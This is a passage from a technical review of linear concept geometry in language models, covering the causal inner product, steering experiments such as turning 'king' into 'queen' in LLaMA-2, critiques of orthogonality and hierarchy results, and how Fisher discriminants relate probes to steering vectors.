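with equality only when v is a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. Of all the displacements that change the target contrast by a given amount, λ̄ therefore disturbs the logits least, as measured by their variance. In the example, adding γ̄ changes the four logits by −2, 0, 0 and 2, while adding λ̄ changes them by −1, 1, −1 and 1, which halves the variance. We should therefore expect λ̄ to have modest side effects even in a model where Assumption 3.3 fails, and clean steering is only weak evidence for the causal interpretation.

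### Reading French and Spanish in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the reading claim on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They took 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia whose next word came from a translation pair such as "musique" and "música". They computed the dot product of each context vector with the French→Spanish direction, which they had estimated from 35 word pairs such as "année" and "año". The dot products were negative for French contexts and positive for Spanish ones, as the theorem predicts. The male→female direction did not distinguish the two languages.

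This test supports γ̄ as a probe but provides no evidence about the causal inner product, because it uses only the plain dot product. It is also easy to pass. Since γ̄ is an average of word differences, γ̄·λ is proportional to the average log-odds of the 35 Spanish words against their French translations. A positive score for a Spanish context means that the model assigns higher log-probabilities to the Spanish words on average, as any competent multilingual model should.

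Marinov and colleagues repeated the test with more languages, and their results for Qwen3-4B show that a direction can also detect differences it was not built to measure. Directions involving French or Spanish separated the two sets of contexts clearly, while male→female and German→English did not. But the Italian→Portuguese direction also separated them to some extent, although it shares no language with French→Spanish. Marinov and colleagues attribute this to shared linguistic structure. Because passages from two Wikipedias differ in many ways besides language, the separation does not show that the directions themselves overlap.

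### Turning "king" into "queen"

Park and colleagues used the conversion in their steering experiment, computing λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ for each concept. They asked ChatGPT-4 for contexts that should end in "king", such as "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary", and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. They then added αλ̄ to the context vector, raised α from 0 to 0.4, and recorded the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king" at each strength.

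The male→female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" and barely changed those of "King". The lower→upper vector did the reverse, and the French→Spanish vector changed neither by much. Park and colleagues ran the same test for the other 24 concepts.

The 15 contexts provide less evidence than their number suggests. The context vector goes directly into the softmax, so steering with concept C changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly

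α λ̄_C·(γ("queen") − γ("king")),

which does not depend on the context. All 15 contexts must shift by the same amount. Substituting the formula for λ̄_C turns this into α times the causal inner product of γ̄_C with the word difference. The experiment therefore measures the angles between concept directions in another form, much like the check on uncorrelated scores in the previous section.

Context does affect which word becomes most likely in the whole vocabulary. After "Long live the", "queen" was the most likely word at a strength of α = 0.2, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the most likely token at 0.2 was "em", the start of words like "emperor", and at 0.3 it was "queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" was most likely at the two highest strengths, with "queen" second.

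The paper compares Euclidean and causal angles, but it does not compare steering by λ̄ with steering by γ̄. By the arithmetic above, adding γ̄_C would change each log-odds by the Euclidean inner product of γ̄_C with the word difference. Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are also nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product, so for many of them γ̄_C might have steered almost as cleanly as λ̄_C. The frequent→infrequent direction is a likely exception, because its Euclidean inner products with many separable concepts are large and its causal ones are much smaller.

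Park and colleagues also leave intermediate layers for future work. An activation there passes through further attention and feed-forward layers before it reaches the output, so its effect on the log-odds is generally not linear, and neither Theorem 2.2 nor Theorem 2.5 applies. Controlling the next word also does not guarantee control of a longer text. Marinov and colleagues found that adding concept vectors shifted log-odds for many concepts but had a limited effect on what the models wrote.

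### Opposite ends of the spectrum

If λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, then λ̄ should lie less along high-variance directions than γ̄ does, and more along low-variance ones. The covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue equal to the variance along it. Multiplying by the inverse divides a vector's component along each eigenvector by that variance. In the four-token example, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, and the high-variance eigenvector accounts for 72% of the squared length of γ̄ for gender but only 5% of that of λ̄.

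Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, found a difference of this kind in real models. They ranked the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance and computed two running totals in that order, one of the shares of a concept vector's squared length and one of the variance. Their statistic, the Gini deviation, is the signed area between the two curves. It is positive for a vector that lies mainly in high-variance directions and negative for one that lies mainly in low-variance directions. A random vector also gets a negative value, between −0.16 and −0.28 in these models, because its squared length is, on average, spread equally across the eigenvectors.

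Each activation-side concept vector was the average difference between the final-layer activations of the two words in each pair, using the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues. The mean Gini deviation over 17 models was −0.282, and it was negative in every model. In 13 of the 17, the concept vectors lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions of the same length. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

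Differences between unembeddings were at the other end of the range. In four models, Acharya and colleagues compared the differences for concept pairs with those for 1,000 random word pairs. The concept pairs averaged about +0.07 and the random pairs about −0.10.

| Model | Random word pairs | Concept word pairs | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 | −0.356 |
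| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 | −0.140 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | +0.073 | −0.389 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 | −0.436 |

Acharya and colleagues interpret this as the network rotating concepts into low-variance directions as it processes a word. In their layer-by-layer measurements, the mean Gini deviation fell from −0.009 for the input word vectors to −0.171 after the first layer and −0.277 at the last. The conversion formula may explain the final-layer result, because a small displacement along a high-variance direction changes many logits. A displacement that changes one contrast and little else therefore has to lie along low-variance directions.

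The agreement is only loose, however. Any matrix that shrinks high-variance directions strongly enough would move vectors the same way, and the Gini deviation measures how far down the spectrum a vector lies, not whether it points along Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. The activations are also taken from the words themselves, so the model has already read "queen" and is predicting what follows it, whereas λ̄ separates contexts where the next word should be "queen" from contexts where it should be "king".

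Fitted probes match the formula less well. Acharya and colleagues found Gini deviations of −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B for probe weights, even though a probe transforms like an unembedding and its weights might therefore be expected to lie near γ̄, at the high-variance end. Their probes distinguish activations of words already read, so the weights need not match γ̄, but the result does not support a simple division with probes at one end and displacements at the other.

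In the same paper, Acharya and colleagues also tested the side effects of steering. They took the parts of each concept vector that lie along the top tenth (high-variance) and bottom tenth (low-variance) of the eigenvectors, and added each part separately at four layers in the second half of the network. They then measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. In Gemma-2-2B, at the strength with the clearest difference, perplexity rose by 4.8% for the high-variance part and 1.8% for the low-variance part. The high-variance part raised perplexity significantly more in four of the five models, the exception being Mistral-7B. The researchers chose the range of usable strengths after running the experiment, and they did not test whether the low-variance part still changed the concept as strongly.

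### Comparing the two sides directly

A more direct test would check whether the observed difference Δλ between matched contexts lies closer to Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ than to γ̄. Jiang and colleagues made a related comparison. They call a concept's representation matched if its embedding and unembedding differences point in the same direction. In LLaMA-2, the plain cosine between the average differences on the two sides was higher when both belonged to the same concept. This shows that the two sides are related, but the comparison used γ̄ without conversion, so it doesn't test whether multiplying by the inverse covariance would bring them closer together.

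The comparison also needs an inner product for embeddings, since a cosine below 1 depends on the coordinates. Whitened coordinates give

cos = γ̄·Δλ / √[(γ̄ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄)(ΔλᵀCov(γ)Δλ)].

This number is the correlation, over all tokens in the vocabulary, between the logit changes that Δλ causes and those that λ̄ causes. A value near 1 would mean that replacing "he" with "she" in a prompt changes the logits in the same pattern as the computed steering vector does. A low value would mean that the replacement changes much besides the intended concept, or that the formula is wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require prompts that differ in only one concept, which are hard to find.

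LLaMA-2 is a poor model for this test. Nguyen and Leng found that all but the top and bottom 1% of the singular values of its unembedding matrix lie in a narrow range in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions. The covariance eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of these values, so the variance is similar in most directions. Multiplying by the inverse covariance therefore does little more than rescale many vectors, and γ̄ and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ may be too close to tell apart. Gemma-2B, where Euclidean angles between word directions failed to capture meaning, would be more informative.

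### Concepts without single-token pairs

The conversion starts from γ̄, so it works only for concepts that have pairs of single tokens. Nguyen and Leng avoid it by starting on the embedding side. They collect activation differences δ₁, …, δ_k from contrasting prompts and assume that a linear map Ψ takes them to a space where each concept is a unit vector μ. In that space they model the normalised differences uᵢ = Ψδᵢ/‖Ψδᵢ‖ as draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere with density proportional to exp(κμ·u), where κ > 0 sets how tightly the draws cluster around μ. The log-likelihood is κμ·Σuᵢ plus a constant, so the best estimate of μ points along Σuᵢ. Mapping it back with Ψ⁻¹ gives the steering direction

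Σᵢ δᵢ/‖Ψδᵢ‖.

They tried Ψ = I and Ψ = Cov(γ)^½, and found that both gave nearly the same direction as the ordinary mean difference. They attribute this to the narrow range of singular values, but the formula also makes the choice of Ψ less important, because Ψ changes only the weight of each difference, not its direction. If the differences are similar to begin with, every choice of Ψ will give a similar sum, so the result does not show that the Euclidean and causal inner products agree in general.

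Nguyen and Leng also repeated the king/queen experiment at the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B with the same 15 contexts. They computed difference vectors by giving the model single words followed by a space. The male→female vector raised the log-odds of "queen", the lower→upper vector raised those of "King", and the French→Spanish vector had little effect. So difference vectors computed from input words can also steer the model's next word, which makes the activations that Acharya and colleagues used more relevant than they might seem. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, moved the first two concepts the wrong way. This may partly reflect how the directions were oriented, since a principal component has no natural sign. Nguyen and Leng did not include Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ in the comparison.

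The method can handle concepts such as truthfulness, which have no word pairs. Nguyen and Leng used six questions with true and false answers to find a direction for truthfulness. Using this direction to pick answers to TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions gave 62.3% accuracy, averaged over three LLaMA-2 chat models, compared with 60.7% for principal component analysis. This tests whether the direction can be used to read truthfulness from a model's representations, not whether it can steer the model's output.

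Valois and colleagues stay on the unembedding side and call a word's ordered list of token unembeddings its frame. The order matters because Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad". For frames with k₁ and k₂ tokens, they define the correlation as

ρ(A, B) = Σⱼ aⱼᵀCov(γ)⁻¹bⱼ / √(k₁k₂),

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the normalised token vectors and the sum runs over the length of the shorter frame. A concept's frame is the one with the smallest total squared distance to the frames of the words that express it. The construction requires the token vectors within a word to be linearly independent, which Valois and colleagues found to be true of over 99% of the dictionary words they examined.

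They detect a concept in a text by correlating the concept's frame with the last few context vectors. As written, their formula puts Cov(γ)⁻¹ between word vectors and context vectors, although under Theorem 2.2 this should be a plain dot product. To guide a model's writing, they take the k most likely next tokens and choose the one whose resulting context correlates best with the concept. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, guiding towards "woman" and away from "man" moved the generated text further in that direction as k increased, though large values of k can make the text incoherent. They ran this quantitative test on only one concept. Because the method selects tokens without adding a vector to the context, it does not test whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns a word direction into a steering vector.

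## Does the causal inner product reveal meaning, or make almost everything orthogonal?

Under the inverse covariance, most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 have nearly orthogonal directions, as the theory requires. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so the angles are evidence about meaning only if they differ from the angles for random lists of words or an untrained model.

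### Angles between 27 concepts

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of their 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They first scaled each direction to length 1, so the values are cosines, and ignored the sign. Ten of the concepts concern verbs, such as "accept"→"accepts" and "begin"→"beginner", and four are pairs of languages. The rest include male→female, country→capital and frequent→infrequent ("bad"→"terrible").

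Most of the values were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks of similar concepts. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did language pairs. Some concepts of different kinds also overlapped. Capitalisation (lower→upper) overlapped with English→French, French→German and German→Spanish, but not with French→Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while English and German each have their own. Their word lists contain pairs such as "April"→"avril" and "ami"→"Freund", where the capitalisation changes along with the language.

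In LLaMA-2, the Euclidean and causal inner products give similar results for most concepts, although frequent→infrequent overlaps much more with separable concepts before whitening than after. Whitening also raised some cosines, so it did not simply push them all towards zero. The cosines between English→French and both French→German and French→Spanish were low before whitening and high after. The cosine between English→French and German→Spanish, the only one of the other three language pairs that does not involve French, was low before whitening and close to zero after.

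The difference was much larger in Gemma-2B, where the Euclidean cosines did not reflect the meaning of the concepts and the causal ones still did. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's shared input and output vectors may make the origin of the space meaningful. But the origin cannot be the direct cause, because moving it adds the same vector to both words in a pair, and that vector cancels when one word is subtracted from the other.

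Uneven variance is a more likely cause. If a single direction held half the variance of the word vectors, the typical Euclidean cosine between two random word differences would be about 0.5, whatever the words meant. Whitening would remove this overlap for random words as well as real concepts.

### Overlap from shared words

Some of the block structure would appear even if the word vectors had nothing to do with meaning. The first six verb concepts are the six possible changes between four forms of a verb: "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". Suppose that the vectors of these forms, a, b, c and d, were orthogonal and equally long. The changes b − a and c − a would still have a cosine of 0.5, because

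(b − a)·(c − a) = a·a,

and each difference has a squared length of 2a·a. Changes with no form in common, such as b − a and d − c, would be orthogonal. Of the 15 pairs among these six concepts, 12 have a form in common, so we should expect a block even without any special relation between the forms.

The same applies to directions between languages, to an extent that depends on how many words the lists share. If the word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, two directions averaged over n₁ and n₂ pairs, with m words in common, would have a cosine of magnitude m / (2√(n₁n₂)). Park and colleagues used 46 pairs for English→French and 35 for French→German. If the two lists shared 20 French words, the magnitude would be 0.25. If they shared none, it would be 0.

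The inner product matters as well as the shared words, because the same lists gave low Euclidean cosines for English→French. The overlap between capitalisation and language is better evidence that the causal inner product can detect a real relation, since pairs such as "always"→"Always" are unlikely to share words with a list of translations.

### Vectors for animals and mammals

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word pairs with "animal" the way "queen" pairs with "king". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

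They start by subtracting the average unembedding and whitening the result:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^−½(γ(y) − E[γ]).

They then look for a vector ℓ that, when added to the context, raises the logits of all animal words by the same amount and leaves the logits of other words unchanged. So ℓ·g(y) must be the same for every animal word and zero for every other word. They scale ℓ so that the value for animal words is ‖ℓ‖².

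In practice, they estimate the direction from a list of animal words as Cov(g_w)⁺E[g_w]. Here g_w is the whitened vector of a random word from the list, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variance. The length of ℓ is the average projection of the words onto this direction.

Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), in conference slides with the same title, list four predictions about these vectors:

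| Prediction | Example |
|---|---|
| A category is orthogonal to the step from it to a subcategory | animal ⊥ mammal − animal |
| A category is orthogonal to the difference between two of its subcategories | animal ⊥ bird − fish |
| Differences at two levels of the hierarchy are orthogonal | animal − plant ⊥ bird − fish |
| Successive steps down the hierarchy are orthogonal | animal − organism ⊥ mammal − animal |

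The predictions follow from the requirement that steering change one thing at a time. For example, changing a bird into a fish should not affect how likely the text is to be about an animal. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement orthogonal to it, so the animal and mammal vectors are not orthogonal to each other. Their cosine is the length of the animal vector divided by the length of the mammal vector.

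Park and colleagues tested the hierarchical theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that records which things are kinds of other things. They found the predicted right angles, and in Gemma-2B the cosines between concept vectors reflected how close the concepts were in WordNet. Categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile formed a polytope, a solid shape with one category at each corner. The method needs single-token words, so it cannot represent a fact such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

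### Nonsense categories give the same result

The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, presented at the same conference, argues that these results are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. The critics ran the original code on three kinds of data for which they did not expect the pattern. They used emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and the original animal categories with Gemma's unembeddings replaced by random, untrained ones. In each case they found much the same right angles as in the original experiments, and the nonsense categories and untrained vectors also formed polytopes.

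The emotions are the weakest of the three cases. The hierarchical theory does not predict that joy and sadness point in opposite directions, which the critics expected because the two are opposites. Joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion, just as birds and fish are both kinds of animal. One can still steer from sadness to joy by adding the difference between their vectors.

The other two cases are harder to answer. A nonsense category has no meaning for the model to represent, and an untrained matrix contains no information about language. If both produce the right angles that Park and colleagues found, those angles cannot show that the model has learned a hierarchy.

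The polytopes are even easier to explain. Five vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions are almost certain to be the corners of a four-dimensional solid, because any one of them is extremely unlikely to lie inside the shape formed by the others.

### Why whitening produces right angles

The simplest case is a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Let Γ be the matrix whose rows are the N unembeddings, and suppose that these rows are linearly independent. If we whiten with ΓᵀΓ/N, the covariance measured from the origin, the inner products between all the whitened vectors form the matrix

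N Γ(ΓᵀΓ)⁺Γᵀ.

The matrix Γ(ΓᵀΓ)⁺Γᵀ projects onto the column space of Γ. Here that is the whole N-dimensional space, so the projection is the identity matrix and every token vector is orthogonal to every other, whatever the original vectors were. Subtracting the average first gives every pair of tokens a cosine of −1/(N − 1) instead, which generalises the equilateral triangle in the earlier three-token example. The difference vectors of two word pairs that share no word are still exactly orthogonal.

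Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors orthogonal, but it does fix how large their inner products are on average. Let the rows of G be the N whitened vectors, so that GᵀG = N I. The squared entries of GGᵀ have the same sum as those of GᵀG, which is N²d. If all the whitened vectors are equally long, the root-mean-square cosine between two different tokens is therefore

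√[(N − d) / (d(N − 1))].

This is close to 1/√d when N is much larger than d. It is 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, and 0.015 for LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 tokens. The formula does not require the vectors to be random, although the critics obtain 1/√d by treating them as random points on a sphere. The formula gives the same number for a trained model and an untrained one, so training can only change which pairs of tokens have the larger cosines.

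Directions averaged over random word pairs also have cosines of about 1/√d after whitening, or 0.016 in LLaMA-2, so we should expect near-zero values for separable concepts by default. Chance doesn't explain the blocks of larger cosines, because 0.2 is about 13 times the typical chance value. These blocks must come either from shared words or from a real relation between the concepts.

The Gemma-2B result partly answers the objection. Both inner products used the same vectors in the same 2,048 dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain why the Euclidean one failed and the causal one worked. The uneven variance described above could explain why unrelated concepts had large Euclidean cosines and why whitening reduced them. It would not explain why related concepts kept larger cosines after whitening, except where their lists share words.

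### Replies and shuffled word lists

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park accepted that the first version of the hierarchical work had too few baselines and described several new ones. One of these replaced each parent category with a random one. The cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child was then no longer close to zero, and Park concluded that the original right angles are not simply a consequence of high dimension.

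Another baseline shuffled the unembeddings among the words, so each category kept its size and its place in the hierarchy but lost its meaning. In Park's illustration, the child category might become {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. The right angles reappeared because the parent category still contained all the child category's words.

We can see why by using plain averages in place of Park's estimator. Suppose that the six word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Let p be the average of all six and c the average of the first three. Then p·p = 1/6 and c·p = 1/6, so

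p·(c − p) = 0.

The child can be any subset of the parent. If the parent consists of six words that are not in the child, c·p is 0 and the cosine between p and c − p is −0.58. A random parent therefore gives a non-zero cosine because it no longer contains the child's words, so this baseline cannot be used to distinguish a hierarchy of meanings from nested lists of words.

Park then split the training words used to estimate each category's vector, so that parent and child no longer shared any. This makes the test much more informative. With separate lists of n_p parent words and n_c child words, unrelated words give a cosine of −1/√(1 + n_p/n_c), while a real hierarchy should still give a value near zero. The difference is easy to see when the lists are of similar length. But if the parent list is 50 times as long as the child list, unrelated words give a cosine of only −0.14, so a result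 near zero is weaker evidence of a hierarchy.

Shared words also affect the comparison with WordNet distances. In the six-word example, the parent and child have a cosine of 0.71 even though the six words are unrelated to one another. Cosines between categories whose word lists do not overlap, such as bird and fish, are more informative.

The objection therefore holds against right angles between unrelated concepts, right angles between a category and a subcategory estimated from overlapping lists, and polytopes as evidence. But it does not show that whitening removes all information about meaning. If a vector is estimated from half the words in a nonsense category, the other half should have an average projection near zero onto it, whereas the theory predicts that every animal word has a projection of ‖ℓ‖² onto the animal vector. The earlier test on word pairs, which 26 of the 27 concepts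 passed, is equally strong because it also left the tested pair out of the estimate.

### Hierarchy from word statistics

Even a real hierarchy in the vectors need not have the origin that Park and colleagues propose. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive one from how often words appear near each other. They measure this with

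M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)],

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear together and P_i is the frequency of word i. On average, M decreases roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet.

Their theory applies to word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from this kind of statistic. In the idealised case, the inner product of two word vectors equals M_ij, and so depends only on the distance between the words. "Bird" and "fish" are both one step from "animal", so

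animal·(bird − fish) = f(1) − f(1) = 0,

where f(k) is the inner product of words k steps apart. Both are three steps from "plant", so animal − plant is also orthogonal to bird − fish. Two of the four predictions thus follow from symmetry, without any requirement about steering.

The prediction that animal is orthogonal to mammal − animal does not follow in this way. Nava and Wyart fitted the curve f(k) = 1.967e^(−1.235k) to a small tree of organisms. Under this curve, the cosine between a word's vector and the step from it to the vector of a word directly below it in the tree would be about −0.6. This does not contradict Park and colleagues, who estimate the animal vector from many animal words, not just the word "animal".

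Nava and Wyart also prove that the main directions of variation should separate broad branches before finer ones, so that plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish. They confirmed this in word2vec and found the same pattern in Gemma-2B's unembeddings. We wouldn't expect random categories to follow the order of the tree, so this pattern is better evidence of learned structure than right angles are. But it also appears in word2vec, a much simpler model trained on word statistics, so it does not specifically support the causal interpretation.

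### Twenty-eight pairs of languages

Marinov and colleagues applied the causal inner product to all 28 pairs of eight languages, four Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They also included three concepts unrelated to language. They tested Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

In Qwen3-4B, most language pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal to each other. Because whitening alone can produce this result, Marinov and colleagues base their interpretation on the exceptions, which tended to follow known similarities between languages. Pairs involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, as in LLaMA-2.

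Focusing on the exceptions is a sensible answer to the objection, but part of the pattern would appear even with unrelated languages. The 28 directions are differences between eight languages, and in 168 of the 378 possible comparisons the two directions share a language. If the eight languages were equally far apart, each of these 168 cosines would have an absolute value of 0.5 and the other 210 would be zero. Only departures from these values can be evidence of linguistic similarity. For example, if Spanish and Portuguese are close together, English→Spanish and English→Portuguese should have a cosine above 0.5.

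Marinov and colleagues also found that the four languages of each family form a tetrahedron approximately orthogonal to the family's direction. Four unrelated vectors of equal length would do the same if the family direction were their average, because the difference between any two would be orthogonal to that average. The unequal distances within the tetrahedron are more informative, because linguistically closer languages lay nearer to one another.

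The study does not compare these angles with Euclidean ones, or with angles from untrained vectors or random groups of words. Its results therefore support the claim that language similarity is still visible after whitening, but not the claim that whitening reveals it better than ordinary coordinates do.

### Transferring concepts between languages

Acharya and colleagues tested the covariance more directly, by asking whether its eigenvectors help to transfer a concept direction from one language to another. The usual method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation or reflection Q that best matches the vectors of the two languages. Their alternative whitens the source vector, applies the alignment, and then reverses the whitening with the covariance of the target language:

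v_target = Σ_target^½ Qᵀ Σ_source^−½ v_source.

The comparison uses fake covariances with the true eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The true covariance should do better than the fake ones if its eigenvectors contain useful information about concepts, and equally well if whitening helps only by shrinking some directions and stretching others.

Across 17 models and four language pairs, the true covariance beat plain Procrustes alignment in 50.3% of cases, and the fake covariance beat it in 51.0%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.95). Without the one pair that included English, the rates were 49.2% and 50.9%. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from adjusting the variances and not from the eigenvectors. But win rates this close to 50% show hardly any benefit from either covariance.

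The experiment tests the transfer of directions, not the angles between concepts. The fitted matrix Q and the final step both change the result, and they can hide differences between covariances. If the source and target covariances were equal and Q were the identity matrix, the two whitening steps would cancel, so a true covariance and a fake one would give the same result. The researchers also added 0.1 times the identity matrix to each covariance, which weakens the whitening in directions where the variance is much smaller than 0.1.

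The effect of a fake covariance on angles is easier to predict. If the random eigenvectors are the columns of V and the eigenvalues are on the diagonal of Λ, the average of the fake inverse over all choices of V is

E[VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ] = (tr Λ⁻¹ / d) I.

On average, the fake inner product is therefore a multiple of the Euclidean one. Euclidean cosines failed to capture meaning in Gemma-2B, where causal cosines worked, so we should expect a typical fake covariance to fail there too. So the eigenvectors can matter for angles even if they do not help with transfer. Acharya and colleagues did not run this comparison on the 27 concepts, though it needs only the unembeddings and the existing word lists.

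### Controls for a claim of orthogonality

A small cosine has to be compared with the cosine the same procedure gives for vectors without meaning. Among 351 pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, most cosines would be smaller than 0.03 and about one would be larger than 0.047. Showing that separable concepts are more orthogonal than this would be difficult, so a more useful test is whether related concepts have larger cosines than unrelated ones.

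| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the vectors among the words, keeping the size and overlap of every list | The pattern comes from shared words or from one list containing another |
| Estimate related concepts from separate lists of words | Related concepts overlap only because they use the same words |
| Use an untrained unembedding matrix of the same size | High dimension and whitening are enough to produce the right angles |
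| Repeat the test with Euclidean angles and with fake covariances | The true covariance adds nothing to the result |
| Compare random word pairs before and after whitening | Whitening only removes uneven variance |
| Test each vector on words not used to estimate it | The vector describes a list and not a concept |

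## When does whitening activations make a probe and a steering vector coincide?

The causal inner product comes from the output layer's word vectors, which limits it to the last layer and mostly to concepts with single-token pairs. Researchers can instead compute the covariance of the activations at any layer and use it for any concept that has labelled examples. Since Fisher's work in 1936, statisticians have used such covariances to turn the difference between two group means into a classifier. Reversing the calculation turns a classifier into a displacement, the kind of vector used for steering.

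### From a mean difference to a probe

Let μ₁ be the mean activation of texts with a concept and μ₀ the mean of texts without it, so that Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. Scoring texts by Δμ·h works badly if activations also vary widely along Δμ within each class, because the two sets of scores then overlap. Fisher's criterion compares the gap between the mean scores with the spread inside the classes:

J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w).

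Here Σ_W = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁ is the within-class covariance, the average of the two classes' covariances weighted by their shares of the data, with π the share that has the concept. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(w·Δμ)² ≤ (wᵀΣ_W w)(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ),

with equality only when w is a multiple of Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. This direction is the Fisher discriminant.

No other score separates the classes better if both are Gaussian with the same covariance. The quadratic terms of the two log-densities then cancel, leaving

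log [p₁(h) / p₀(h)] = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹h + constant.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that logistic regression estimates the same direction for such classes.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used both Δμ and the discriminant to study how LLaMA-2 represents the truth of simple statements. They consider a second feature that varies independently of truth, along a direction not quite perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts the probe away from the truth direction to cancel this feature. The mean difference does not tilt, so they estimate the truth direction with it and call Δμ·h the mass-mean probe. They multiply Δμ by Σ_W⁻¹ only when scoring statements from the same distribution as the training data, because the tilt depends on how much the second feature varies and can make the probe less accurate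 on texts where that amount is different.

### From a probe back to a displacement

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) addresses the reverse step for brain recordings. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) recover the brain signal perfectly. Someone who took a large weight as evidence that a sensor picks up the brain signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor does.

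To find where the signal does appear, we can regress each coordinate of the activation on the probe's score s = w·h. Writing h = as + ε, apart from a constant, with ε uncorrelated with s, and taking the covariance of both sides with s gives

a = Cov(h, s) / Var(s) = Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w),

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations together. The vector a is the activation pattern, and usually only its direction Σ_h w matters. If the heartbeat is uncorrelated with the signal, the pattern in the two-sensor example is (1, 0), so the signal appears only in the first sensor.

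Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of each recording. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern, while the activation patterns reached at least 0.96. Haufe and colleagues note that weights can be used as patterns only if the channels are uncorrelated. The channels' variances must also be equal, because with Σ_h = diag(25, 1) the weights (0.2, 1) have the pattern (5, 1).

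For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the means,

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Setting w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_W w = Δμ and Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ]Δμ.

The number in brackets is positive, so multiplying the probe by either covariance gives a vector in the direction of Δμ. Multiplying the second equation by Σ_h⁻¹ shows that Σ_h⁻¹Δμ and Σ_W⁻¹Δμ also point the same way, so the researcher can use either covariance to build the probe.

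A least-squares probe, which predicts a label y of 0 or 1, gives the same result. Its weights are Σ_h⁻¹Cov(h, y), and

Cov(h, y) = πμ₁ − π[πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀] = π(1 − π)Δμ.

Whitening makes the two directions identical. When each activation h becomes Σ^−½h, a displacement changes in the same way, but a probe has to become Σ^½w to keep its scores. For the Fisher discriminant,

Σ^½w = Σ^½Σ⁻¹Δμ = Σ^−½Δμ,

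which is the whitened mean difference.

### How far apart they are before whitening

Suppose Σ_W = diag(25, 1) and Δμ = (5, 1). The classes differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate, although the difference in means is five times as large in the first. The Fisher discriminant is (5/25, 1/1) = (0.2, 1).

| | Original coordinates | Whitened coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference Δμ | (5, 1) | (1, 1) |
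| Probe w | (0.2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between them | 0.38 | 1 |

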